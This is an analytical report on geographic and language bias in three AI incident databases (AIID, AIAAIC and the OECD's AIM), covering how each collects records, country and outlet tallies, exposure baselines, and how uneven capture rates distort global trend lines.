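# Geographic and Language Bias in AI Incident Database Statistics

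## How the three databases find and record AI incidents

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an artificial intelligence system harmed someone or came close to it. Policymakers, researchers and journalists use counts from these databases, often to show that AI harm is growing or is more common in one sector than another. Most published figures come from three databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). All three depend largely on news reports, and they record events in the United States and events covered by English-language media far more often than events elsewhere.

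The imbalance makes a low count hard to interpret. A country with four entries may have had few harms. It may use few AI systems and so have little exposure, meaning little opportunity for AI to cause harm. Or its newspapers may have covered dozens of cases that the people who maintain the databases never saw. This last possibility is called coverage bias, a difference between places or languages in the chance that a harm of the same kind is recorded.

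The databases rely on the press because few laws require anyone to report AI harm. American aviation has mandatory incident reporting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, AI had no such requirement, so the founders worked from cases notorious enough to have reached the popular or research press. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists the reporting duties that now exist under the EU's AI Act and California and New York statutes, none of which requires authorities to publish the reports they receive.

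### What each one counts

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, opened the AIID to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, another non-profit, now runs the database, which held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event that harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a part. Editors apply a but-for test, excluding an event if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They classify a weakness or danger that has not yet led to an event separately, as an "issue".

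A report is one source document, usually a news article, and a single incident can have many reports. If a local paper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later opens an inquiry, the AIID has two reports and one incident. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found 759 incidents and more than 3,500 reports in the AIID in September 2024, an average of between four and five reports per incident. Anyone tallying by language or outlet has to choose whether to count incidents or reports, since counting reports gives an event with forty articles forty times the weight of an event with one.

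The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, released the first version of its monitor in late 2023 as the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not. In mid-2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. Calling all 14,530 events "incidents" therefore includes events that the OECD classifies as potential harm. The AIID, by contrast, counts a near miss as an incident.

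AIAAIC has the widest scope of the three. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, independent resource, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It covers incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to" AI, algorithms and automation, and the words "relating to" make that scope broad. Agarwal and Nene object to entries on smog from the gas turbines of an xAI data centre and on industrial waste from Microsoft's Mekaguda data centre in India, because no AI application caused either harm. Both entries would probably fail the AIID's but-for test. A database that includes harm from AI's physical infrastructure will record incidents in places that host data centres, whether or not anyone there uses the models.

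In September 2024, Agarwal and Nene put AIAAIC at 1,009 incidents and 411 issues. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled all three databases up to early September 2026, dropped AIM entries that described no actual harm, and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM. About two thirds of the pooled total therefore comes from AIM and depends on the languages of its news sources.

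### Submission and editing at the AIID

To find the AIID's first entries, a research assistant drew key words from existing lists of links about AI failures, ran a series of Google searches and read whatever looked relevant on the first three pages of results. The entries excluded hypothetical and purely academic cases. This method finds incidents that are already prominent in the language of the key words. McGregor (2021) acknowledged in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the database was still English-only eight months after its launch.

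Today anyone can submit a source through a web form, giving its address, title, authors, dates and full text. An editor enters the source as a report, then searches the existing records to decide whether the report belongs to a known incident or needs a new one. The editor creates a new incident only if the source establishes a specific event, a causal role for AI, and harm or near harm. The editor then writes a short title and a description of about 500 characters, assigns a date, and tags the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the system.

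Language affects the first step of collection because submissions depend on what contributors happen to read. Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence with contributors that most submit passively, sending in articles they come across that describe an incident. Some also run keyword alerts and searches or use translation software on foreign sources. Only 123 named contributors made most of the 5,866 submissions to date. If only Indonesian papers cover an event in Jakarta, it will be submitted only if a contributor, named or anonymous, reads Indonesian or searches for such events.

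The rules on evidence add a second bias, towards places with open institutions. Atherton and McGregor prefer to base a new record on a public primary document, such as a court filing, a recall report or a regulator's notice. Courts and agencies routinely put these online in some countries but publish little in others. The second choice is independent reporting with clear sourcing and a stable address. Between sources of similar quality, the editor should take the earliest one without a paywall. A paywalled article can still be used when it has facts that no other source has, so this preference seldom excludes a case outright, but a case takes extra work if its only detailed account is behind a regional newspaper's paywall.

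Agarwal and Nene compared the structures of the two curated databases and found that AIAAIC has a country field but the AIID does not. In the AIID, the location appears in the title and description, if at all. Under the 2026 guide, editors should name the state for local American events where it matters, and the country for events elsewhere when the institution or town would otherwise be ambiguous. Researchers who want to count AIID incidents by country must first work out each incident's country from the text.

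### AIAAIC's undocumented sources

AIAAIC also takes submissions from the public. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Charlie Pownall of AIAAIC, describes a broader range of sources than the AIID's, including legal dockets and research as well as news reports. It reports that the repository holds more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more documents "from all around the globe".

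That phrase comes without a breakdown by language or country. On the front page of its public spreadsheet, AIAAIC describes itself as an independent, open, public interest initiative and links to a submission form, but does not explain where its coverage is thin. The entry in the OECD's catalogue has no such explanation either. No statement by AIAAIC on the limits of its sources was found, although the other two databases have published statements on theirs. This is a problem because AIAAIC is the one of the two curated databases that has a country column, which makes it easier to map.

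*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an outside study of 1,331 incidents involving children, draws on all three databases and describes them as relying mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. The study did not code country or region, so this description is a judgement based on working through the records rather than a measurement.

### AIM before and after November 2024

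AIM has no contributors and instead gets its material from Event Registry, a commercial news-monitoring service that collects articles and groups those about the same happening into an "event". In November 2024, AIM changed how it selects incidents from this coverage.

The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that the older method processed more than 150,000 English articles a day. Software first marked the named things in each sentence, such as companies, products and people. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on English text, then took two of these names at a time and estimated whether the sentence described an AI incident involving both. Given a sentence about a Tesla on Autopilot that ran through a junction and killed a 22-year-old, it might test the pair "Tesla" and "Autopilot", or "Autopilot" and the victim's name. The developers trained it on 766 positive examples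 and 996 negative ones, choosing negatives that resembled real incidents to make the task hard. The design suits events involving well-known companies, products or people, because a sentence about "a computer system" at an unnamed welfare office gives the classifier far fewer names to pair.

The classifier reached 89% precision and 90% recall on test sentences. Recall here is the share of true incidents in the test set that the classifier found, so an event that no searched article mentioned cannot count as a miss.

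Suppose, for illustration, that the English articles in the supply mention 50 of every 100 harms of some kind in one country and 2 of every 100 in another. The capture rate, the share of a place's harms that end up in the database, is the share that the articles mention multiplied by the classifier's recall. With 90% recall in both countries, the capture rate is 45% in the first and 1.8% in the second, a 25-fold difference. Even perfect recall would raise the second country's rate only to 2%.

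Since November 2024 large language models have done the sorting, in these steps:

1. AIM retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".
2. A small model (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) reads each event's summary and discards what looks irrelevant. A larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
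3. The same models classify the individual articles. If most of them point to a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model (o3-mini) writes the title and summary and fills in the details, including the country where the event took place. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen according to each outlet's rank in its own country.
5. AIM compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already on file, and o3-mini decides whether they describe the same thing.

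The OECD mentions geography as an aim only in the fourth step, where the ranking should balance the popularity of outlets against "fair geographical representation". The ranking applies only within events that have already passed the first three steps. Choosing a Brazilian article over an American one may improve the summary of a Brazilian case, and perhaps its country label, but it cannot add a Brazilian case that was missing from the supply. The OECD reports no error rate for the country labels.

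The OECD's documentation does not make clear whether the monitor now takes in articles in other languages. The older description specifies English articles. The current one gives the same figure of over 150,000 news articles a day, but refers to world news and "reputable international news outlets" without naming a language. The change could reflect a wider intake or just looser wording. The OECD's post launching the monitor instead gives 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day. Even if Event Registry supplies Thai or Arabic articles, the methodology does not show how well it recognises AI concepts in them when assigning the tags used in the first step.

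It is unclear how many incidents and hazards AIM adds each day, because its current methodology gives two figures, about 10 and about 30. At 30 a day since November 2024, AIM would have added over 17,000 entries by mid-2026, more than it held in total. The lower figure therefore fits better, unless the rate rose late in that period.

AIM can also count the same event more than once. It gathers articles on an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Coverage of trials, inquiries and anniversaries comes well after that. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had a part in self-harm, they got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, three individual cases remained. The effect is probably uneven between countries, because it adds entries only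 where the press keeps returning to a story.

### The path from harm to entry

Mengesha and colleagues combine these mechanisms into a scheme of six filters between a harm and its entry in a database: someone must detect the harm; someone must attribute it to an AI failure; a record of it must be created and survive; that record must reach a person who discloses or reports it; the database must capture the report; and the report must fall within the database's scope. Several biases, including those of geography and language, act at more than one of these stages, and the researchers argue that these biases "compound multiplicatively".

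Let p1 be the share of harms that people detect, p2 the share of detected harms that they attribute to AI, and so on up to p6. The capture rate, or the share of harms that reach the database, is then p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5 × p6. The paper gives no numbers for the stages, so the percentages here are invented for illustration. If 90% of cases pass each stage in one country, 53% of its harms reach the database. If 70% pass each stage in another, 12% do. Neither country's rate looks alarming at any single stage, but the first country ends up with more than four times as many entries for the same amount of harm.

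Their example of a harm that is unlikely to enter a database is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises the residents of certain postcodes. Refused applicants see only their own refusals, so it is doubtful that anyone will detect the pattern, and more doubtful that they will attribute it to a model. No claimant has the money to sue, so there is no court file, and no journalist reports the story. The lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the harm.

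If a local newspaper had run the story, an AIID contributor would still have had to find and understand it. The editor would then have had to apply the AIID's rule on aggregate harm. Under that rule, a source that shows only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable decisions behind it, counts as an issue until someone can establish the underlying incidents. The subject was within AIM's scope, since its older documentation lists even a simple statistical credit-scoring system as an example of AI, but an article in the local language would have fallen outside the English-language articles AIM collects.

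The example at the other extreme is an American chatbot that produces a shocking output, goes viral and draws a public statement from its maker. Such statements are rarer than the example suggests. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Even in the United States, the best-covered country, disclosure therefore depends on journalists, litigants and researchers. Places with fewer of them can't rely on corporate reporting instead.

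The first four filters apply before any editor or algorithm at a database sees the case. Better collection can raise only p5 and, if the database changes its definitions, p6. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so if both rank the same country first, the second ranking adds little to the first.

### The operators' own warnings

In July 2021, when the AIID published its first complete classification of incidents, McGregor added a notice acknowledging that the data was geographically biased because the people submitting incidents were largely in the English-speaking world. McGregor also acknowledged a bias towards certain companies, since employees of the Partnership's member organisations had reported much of the original data.

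In the coverage section of the October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor write that which incidents enter the archive depends on visibility, language, press freedom, legal access, institutional disclosure, editors' capacity and how easily sources can be searched. They expect the archive to overrepresent rich countries, the English-language press, and cases that involve well-known companies or made a dramatic story. It may underrepresent harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm that occurs as part of ordinary administration. They tell researchers not to treat an absence of records from a country as an absence of incidents there, and not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

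The OECD admits less about its sample than the AIID does. It recognises that the entries in AIM probably represent "only a subset" of all incidents and hazards worldwide, and at the launch it called the cases that reach the media the tip of the iceberg. However, a random subset would still give accurate proportions by country. The AIID's guide states the direction of its sample's bias, though it does not estimate its size.

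## What tallies of countries, sources and languages show

The most detailed count by country covers only AIAAIC and dates from 5 May 2024, when the repository held 905 incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found the country label "USA" on 424 of them, or 46.9%. The United Kingdom had 59 (6.5%), China 53 (5.9%), India 21 (2.3%) and Canada 18 (2.0%). Another 26 incidents had the label "USA; Global", and 21 had just "Global".

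Counting "USA; Global" as American brings the US total to 450, or 49.7%. The real figure may be higher, because Agarwal and Nene list only the seven most common labels. The other 283 incidents, nearly a third of the total, have rarer labels, some of which may pair the United States with another country. AIAAIC has grown since May 2024, but nobody seems to have published a newer count by country.

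### Outlets, submitters and language in the AIID

The AIID has no country field, so Agarwal and Nene counted news outlets and submitters instead. The Guardian led with 143 reports, followed by the Verge (95), the New York Times (94), the Washington Post (71), Wired (69), Vice (54), and Reuters and the BBC (53 each). All eight are American or British. Together they supplied 632 of the roughly 3,500 reports in the database that September, less than a fifth, so the list doesn't cover the sources of most reports.

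A tally of reports also depends on how long submitters keep searching. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded the AIID on 10 March 2025, when it had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Each incident had between 1 and 58 reports. One prolific submitter described adding articles to an incident until new ones had nothing to add or time ran out. Richards and colleagues therefore decided not to use the number of reports to measure media attention.

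Seven submitters supplied just over 70% of the 657 incidents in Agarwal and Nene's count. One of the seven is "Anonymous" (96 incidents), which could be any number of people, and another is AIAAIC (25 incidents), so the two curated databases are not independent. The other five, all named contributors, supplied 52% of the incidents. When so few people supply so much of the data, one contributor's interests can shape the record. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, an American system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspected that the cluster reflected the small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports.

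There are descriptions of the languages the AIID draws on, but no counts or percentages. Richards and colleagues list as a limitation of the dataset that its incidents come "almost exclusively from media reports in English". The AI Incident Database's undated *Database Roadmap* similarly describes the archive as collected from "the English reading world".

### African incidents in AIM and the AIID

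The newest geographic figures cover only Africa. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, put African incidents at about 1.3% of AIM and 4.2% of the AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, around 18% of the world's population. Its share of the population is therefore about 14 times its share of incidents in AIM and a little over four times its share in the AIID.

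Iradukunda doesn't explain how the incidents were assigned to countries, and describes the percentages as averages over the period, so they may differ from Africa's share of all entries. If the difference is small, the mid-2026 totals imply about 60 African incidents in the AIID and between 120 and 190 in AIM, depending on whether hazards are included. AIM would then hold more African cases than the AIID, despite its lower percentage.

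Iradukunda considers the gap structural, not a failure of the databases, because AIID editors already scan African news sources and fact-checking services. Most of the African incidents involve deepfakes, scams or fraud, which are easy to discover, while monitoring of less visible AI harms in Africa is underdeveloped.

Collection methods also seem to affect these percentages. The African share of the AIID was three times that of AIM, although both databases covered the continent over the same period, with the same newspapers and courts. One plausible reason is that the AIID's editors deliberately searched African sources. Another is that AIM has repeated entries for heavily covered stories, and duplicates from one region reduce every other region's share.

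AIM's software assigns a country to each event, so a full count by country should be possible. Published analyses have sorted the data in other ways. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups AIM's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker for the AIID has filters for risk domain, timing, purpose and severity, but not for country. The "Spatial View" listed in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* arranges incidents by how similar their texts are, not by where they happened.

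### Population and AI use as baselines

A high American share could reflect more AI use instead of bias. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities: the scale of use, the frequency of harm per use, and the likelihood that someone reports the harm. In the terms used here:

entries = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × capture rate

To isolate differences in the capture rate, one first has to take out exposure.

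Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United States used a generative AI product, compared with 17.8% worldwide. Americans in this age group are therefore about 1.76 times as likely to be users as people of the same age worldwide. Since Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, they make up roughly 7.4% of its AI users, assuming that the working-age share of the population is similar everywhere.

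The table below applies the same calculation to other countries, using rounded population figures. The Chinese rate of 15.4% comes from an earlier edition of Microsoft's estimates, reported in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The calculation compares it with the world average of 15.1% for the first half of 2025. France is not among Agarwal and Nene's seven most common labels, so at most 18 incidents carry the label "France".

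| Country | Share of AIAAIC incidents | Share of world population | Estimated share of AI users | Incident share ÷ population share | Incident share ÷ user share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.9% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 11 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 6.5% | 0.85% | 2.0% | 8 | 3 |
| Canada | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4 | 2 |
| France | at most 2.0% | 0.84% | 2.3% | at most 2.4 | at most 0.9 |
| China | 5.9% | 17.3% | 17.6% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

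The United States has 11 times as many incidents as expected from its population, and about 6 times as many as expected from its number of AI users. Greater AI use explains some of this lead, but not most of it. The United States ranks 21st in Microsoft's table, behind France, Spain and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is among AIAAIC's most common labels.

Britain and France have similar populations and similar rates of AI use (42.2% and 47.8%), but AIAAIC had 59 incidents labelled UK and no more than 18 labelled France. The most obvious explanation is language, though Britain might also have more AI companies or more journalists interested in AI.

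These ratios are rough. Microsoft starts from telemetry on Windows devices and adjusts for other devices, internet access and population, and that adjustment is large for countries where most people go online by phone. Its measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day. Still, for exposure alone to account for the American share of incidents, the average American user would need more than ten times the exposure of the average user elsewhere. The incidents also run only to May 2024, while most of the usage figures come from early 2026. The American share of AI use may well have been larger when many of the incidents happened.

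Harm per use may also differ between countries. Iradukunda cites research showing that models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data. If the same number of conversations causes more harm in Hausa than in English, the difference in capture rates is larger than it appears in the table.

For Africa, one can only estimate the share of AI users from a range of assumed usage rates. At Microsoft's average for the Global South, 15.4%, Africans would make up about 16% of the world's AI users, and at half that rate, about 8%. Even at the lower rate, Africa's share of AIM is only a sixth of its share of users. Its share of the AIID is about half its share of users, a gap that a still lower rate of use could close.

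### Driverless cars and facial recognition

The number of chatbot users is a poor baseline for systems that harm people who never chose to use them, such as a driverless car that hits a pedestrian. The relevant exposure for these cars is the distance they drive in each country, which can be very uneven. Cruise, a robotaxi company with 12 incidents in Agarwal and Nene's count of the AI Incident Database (AIID), carried passengers only in American cities, so an American share of 100% would be correct for its cars. Tesla had 39 incidents in the same count. The AIID's analysis of news reports found a cluster of self-driving incidents in every year it covered.

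Cars alone cannot explain the American lead, however. AIAAIC had 86 automotive incidents in May 2024. Even if all of them were American, which is surely an overestimate, removing them would leave 338 American incidents out of 819, or 41%.

For facial recognition, exposure is the number of faces that police, shops or border agencies scan and compare. The people scanned are not users in Microsoft's sense. China has very large networks of public cameras, so its 5.9% share of incidents would probably look even lower relative to the number of faces scanned than it does relative to the number of chatbot users.

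Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on deployment and use do not exist or are not public. They propose defining a narrow question before counting anything, specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. For example, one could ask how many people police wrongly arrested in a year out of all those facial recognition flagged as a match. If the number of matches in each country were known, comparisons between countries could account for differences in exposure, though differences in reporting would remain.

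### Developer, outlet and place of harm

A country label can refer to where the company is based or where people were harmed. According to Agarwal and Nene, AIAAIC's label covers an incident's "geographic origin and/or primary extent", which allows either. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a November 2024 case in which search algorithm changes by Google, an American company, cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. If AIAAIC labels such cases "USA", part of the American share is harm to people elsewhere.

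It is hard to tell how large that part is, because the share of incidents involving American companies is uncertain and none of the figures below is a count of American developers. Agarwal and Nene write that AIID incidents predominantly involve systems from American companies, but the six American companies in their list of top deployers account for only 24% of incidents. Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies were behind 35% of incidents, but their list of these companies includes Chinese firms such as Baidu and Tencent. In the pooled data of Allmendinger and colleagues, a quarter of incidents involved a company registered with the US securities regulator. This group includes some foreign firms but leaves out OpenAI, a private company linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

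The "Global" label also makes the country counts slightly less precise. Agarwal and Nene list six incidents from 2024 with that label, four of which concern products of American companies: Adobe's Firefly, Microsoft's Copilot and two cases involving OpenAI. Other incidents are labeled "USA; Global", and it isn't clear what separates the two groups. Counting every "Global" incident as American would raise the US share only to 52%.

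An outlet's nationality is a weak guide to where the harm occurred. The AIID includes cases involving a racist chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, a French interior decorator whom scammers convinced that she was dating Brad Pitt, and fake nude images of schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain, which Reuters reported in English. English-language sources can therefore cover incidents in non-English-speaking countries, but the database only picks up those striking enough for an English-language outlet to cover or a contributor to translate.

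Coverage can also differ between cases already in the database. In 2023, pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, allegedly circulated AI-generated nude images of classmates, much as in Almendralejo. Richards and colleagues identify the New Jersey case as one of three incidents with considerably more reports than the rest, even though the police had recovered no images. Counting reports therefore gives the New Jersey case more weight than the Almendralejo one.

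A single incident can also involve many harms. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 AIID incidents from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. Some incidents described one person and others described groups of users. The researchers used software to estimate the total number of harmful conversations at between 10,014 and 110,025. A country's share of incidents can therefore differ greatly from its share of people harmed.

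### Kinds of risk in six countries' news

An excess of American sources distorts the number of incidents by country, and it can also distort the mix of AI harms if that mix differs between countries' newspapers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, tested whether it does. They collected English-language articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort the effects into seven categories of risk. An article could fall into more than one category.

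The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered four of the categories.

| Risk category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 38.6 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
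| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

The researchers ran a chi-square test on each of the seven categories to check whether differences this large would be likely by chance if coverage did not depend on country. The differences were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. The evidence is weak for misinformation (p = 0.026) and for human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI (p = 0.04), and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running seven tests. The evidence for the other four categories is much stronger.

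A database that relies heavily on American news will tend to reflect the mix of risks that American outlets cover. For example, malicious use appeared in 31% of the American articles and 38% of the British ones. The difference in an incident database may be smaller or larger, because the study counted articles about risks in general, including predictions and opinion pieces.

The study probably understates the variation between countries. It used only English-language articles, but most people in India and Israel read the news in other languages. The search terms also had an American slant, since 31 came from New York Times articles and nine from articles in the AIID. The researchers could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), made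 a similar comparison across 27 countries but also used only English-language articles. No comparison of this kind yet shows what Hindi, Arabic or Portuguese newspapers report about AI harm.

### Recent studies that use the databases

Researchers who build on these databases now tend to acknowledge the bias without measuring it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, an October 2026 study of incidents involving children, took 1,143 of its 1,331 cases from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The study warns that its figures "should not be read as global" and that children in under-reported regions are probably under-represented. Two team members annotated each case by hand for the type of harm and the failure behind it, but not for the country. Recording the country could have shown whether the sexualised images that dominate the data are equally prominent outside the English-speaking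 world.

Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge in their November 2026 study of corporate disclosures that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Of the 1,901 incidents they matched to securities filings, 76% involved Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon or Microsoft. In half of the matched incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing. The researchers acknowledge that this share may differ for companies with less press coverage.

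## What coverage bias does to trend lines

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly count had stayed below 100 until 2022. The report also charts AIM's monthly incidents, excluding hazards. The monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

Stanford HAI warns that the AIID's coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases, and that its totals change, even for past years, as editors add incidents. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) plots the same AIID series as a single line for "World"; the 2025 edition was titled *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. Our World in Data cautions that the series probably undercounts incidents, especially in regions with less media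 coverage.

These warnings are mostly about the size of the counts, so a reader could accept them and still trust the trend. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, calls the counts severe underestimates, yet takes the rise from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 and then 362 as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. This inference holds only if the databases miss the same fraction of the world's harms every year.

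### Growth in a pooled total

For the whole world, the number of recorded incidents is a sum over regions:

recorded incidents = sum over regions of (exposure × harm per unit of exposure × capture rate)

Any of the three factors can change in one region and not in the others.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than levels, because stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods using a fixed measurement protocol. This is right within a single region. If a database captures 5% of harms in each of two years and harms rise from 1,000 to 1,500, recorded harms rise from 50 to 75, which is the same 50% increase.

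Coverage bias distorts a world total more easily. In the invented example below, regions A and B each have 1,000 harms in the first year, but the database captures 20% of them in A and only 2% in B.

| | Harms in A | Harms in B | Capture rate in A | Capture rate in B | Recorded | Growth in harms | Growth in record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 2% | 220 | | |
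| Second year, if harms rise | 1,100 | 2,000 | 20% | 2% | 260 | 55% | 18% |
| Second year, if coverage of B improves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 6% | 260 | 0% | 18% |

The record shows only a third of the true growth in harms, even though both capture rates stay constant, as the argument about stable bias requires. This is because recorded growth is an average of the regions' growth rates, weighted by each region's share of recorded incidents. Region A has 200 of the 220 recorded incidents, so its 10% growth gets 91% of the weight, although only half the harms happen there. If harms had doubled in A and risen by 10% in B, the record would have exaggerated the growth instead.

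If each region's capture rate stays constant, the database therefore shows the correct global growth in harm only if those rates are equal across regions, if harm grows equally fast everywhere, or if, with many regions, the errors happen to cancel. The tallies by country make equal rates implausible, and there is little reason to expect equal growth, since AI products reach countries at different times.

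African incidents, for example, make up about 1.3% of AIM's total. If AI harm in Africa doubled and nothing else changed, AIM's average of 326 incidents a month would rise by about four, too few to notice in a series that reached 435 in a single month.

If coverage of B improves and harms stay flat, the record is again 260, so nobody can tell from the total whether harms grew by 55% or not at all. Splitting the total by region would show B's recorded incidents rising from 20 to 60, but the rise would look the same whether harms in B had tripled or coverage had improved.

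### When the capture rate changes

AIM's capture rate probably changed in November 2024, when large language models replaced its older, English-only classifier. Stanford HAI describes the current pipeline as multilingual, and AIM's entries support this. One from December 2026, about securities regulation in China, gives the slang term for insider trading in Chinese characters. If the switch brought in other languages, it raised capture rates outside the English-speaking world more than in the United States, much as in the table's last row. Stanford HAI's chart draws the months before and after the switch as one line.

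The OECD is re-annotating its older entries with the new method to make the series consistent. This can remove old entries that the newer models classify as irrelevant, but it can't add events that the old classifier missed unless the OECD also searches the old news again. The OECD's methodology mentions re-annotating only the incidents and hazards already collected, so the early part of the line may stay too low relative to the later part. Running both methods on the same months of news would measure the jump caused by the change in method, but the OECD describes no such test in its methodology.

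Re-annotation also makes the running total of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) hard to interpret. Its website listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, up from about 16,358 in mid-July. That is a net gain of about 23 a day, but the totals don't show how much of it comes from new events and how much from corrections to old ones.

The AIID's capture rate depends on what a few editors decide to look for. Based on the numbering in Atherton's roundups, the database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 (Atherton 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, August 2026). Fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had gone back through its local news. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm happens in a country.

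Late additions also change the totals for past years. Stanford HAI's series starts in 2012, eight years before the AIID opened, so it must count incidents by the year they happened, not the year they were entered. Six of the 15 Kosovo incidents date from 2025 but were added after Stanford HAI published its figure of 362, so they will raise the 2025 total in any later edition that uses the updated data.

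The latest year in an incident database is always the least complete. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for the AIID's driverless-car incidents. A total compiled soon after a year ends will miss many of that year's later events, which makes recent growth look too small. Growth can also look too large if editors have started searching more. These two errors may not be the same size, and they probably differ between countries, because editors may take years to find an event that only a local paper covered.

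Even if a database never changed its procedures, the share of incidents it captures would still vary with press coverage. Atherton told TIME magazine that the rise in AIID incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The databases can also add to that attention. Abraham and colleagues recount that an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and that four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

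*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes an opposing effect. As AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage, so a growing share goes unreported. The proposal suggests that this effect probably far outweighs the extra attention, in which case the AIID understates the growth in harm. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, and the balance may differ between countries. For example, a stalled robotaxi may no longer be news in San Francisco, while the first to stall in another country may make the front page there.

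### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD has tried to correct for media attention by dividing AIM's incidents and hazards by the number of AI-related news events. It writes on AIM's website that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news", but in January 2026 it described the share as stable. Both statements could be true of different periods, but the OECD doesn't give the period for either.

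Dividing the number of recorded incidents by the amount of AI news removes one distortion. If newspapers everywhere doubled their coverage of AI, including its harms, while the harm itself stayed the same, recorded incidents and AI news would both double, and the ratio would rightly stay flat.

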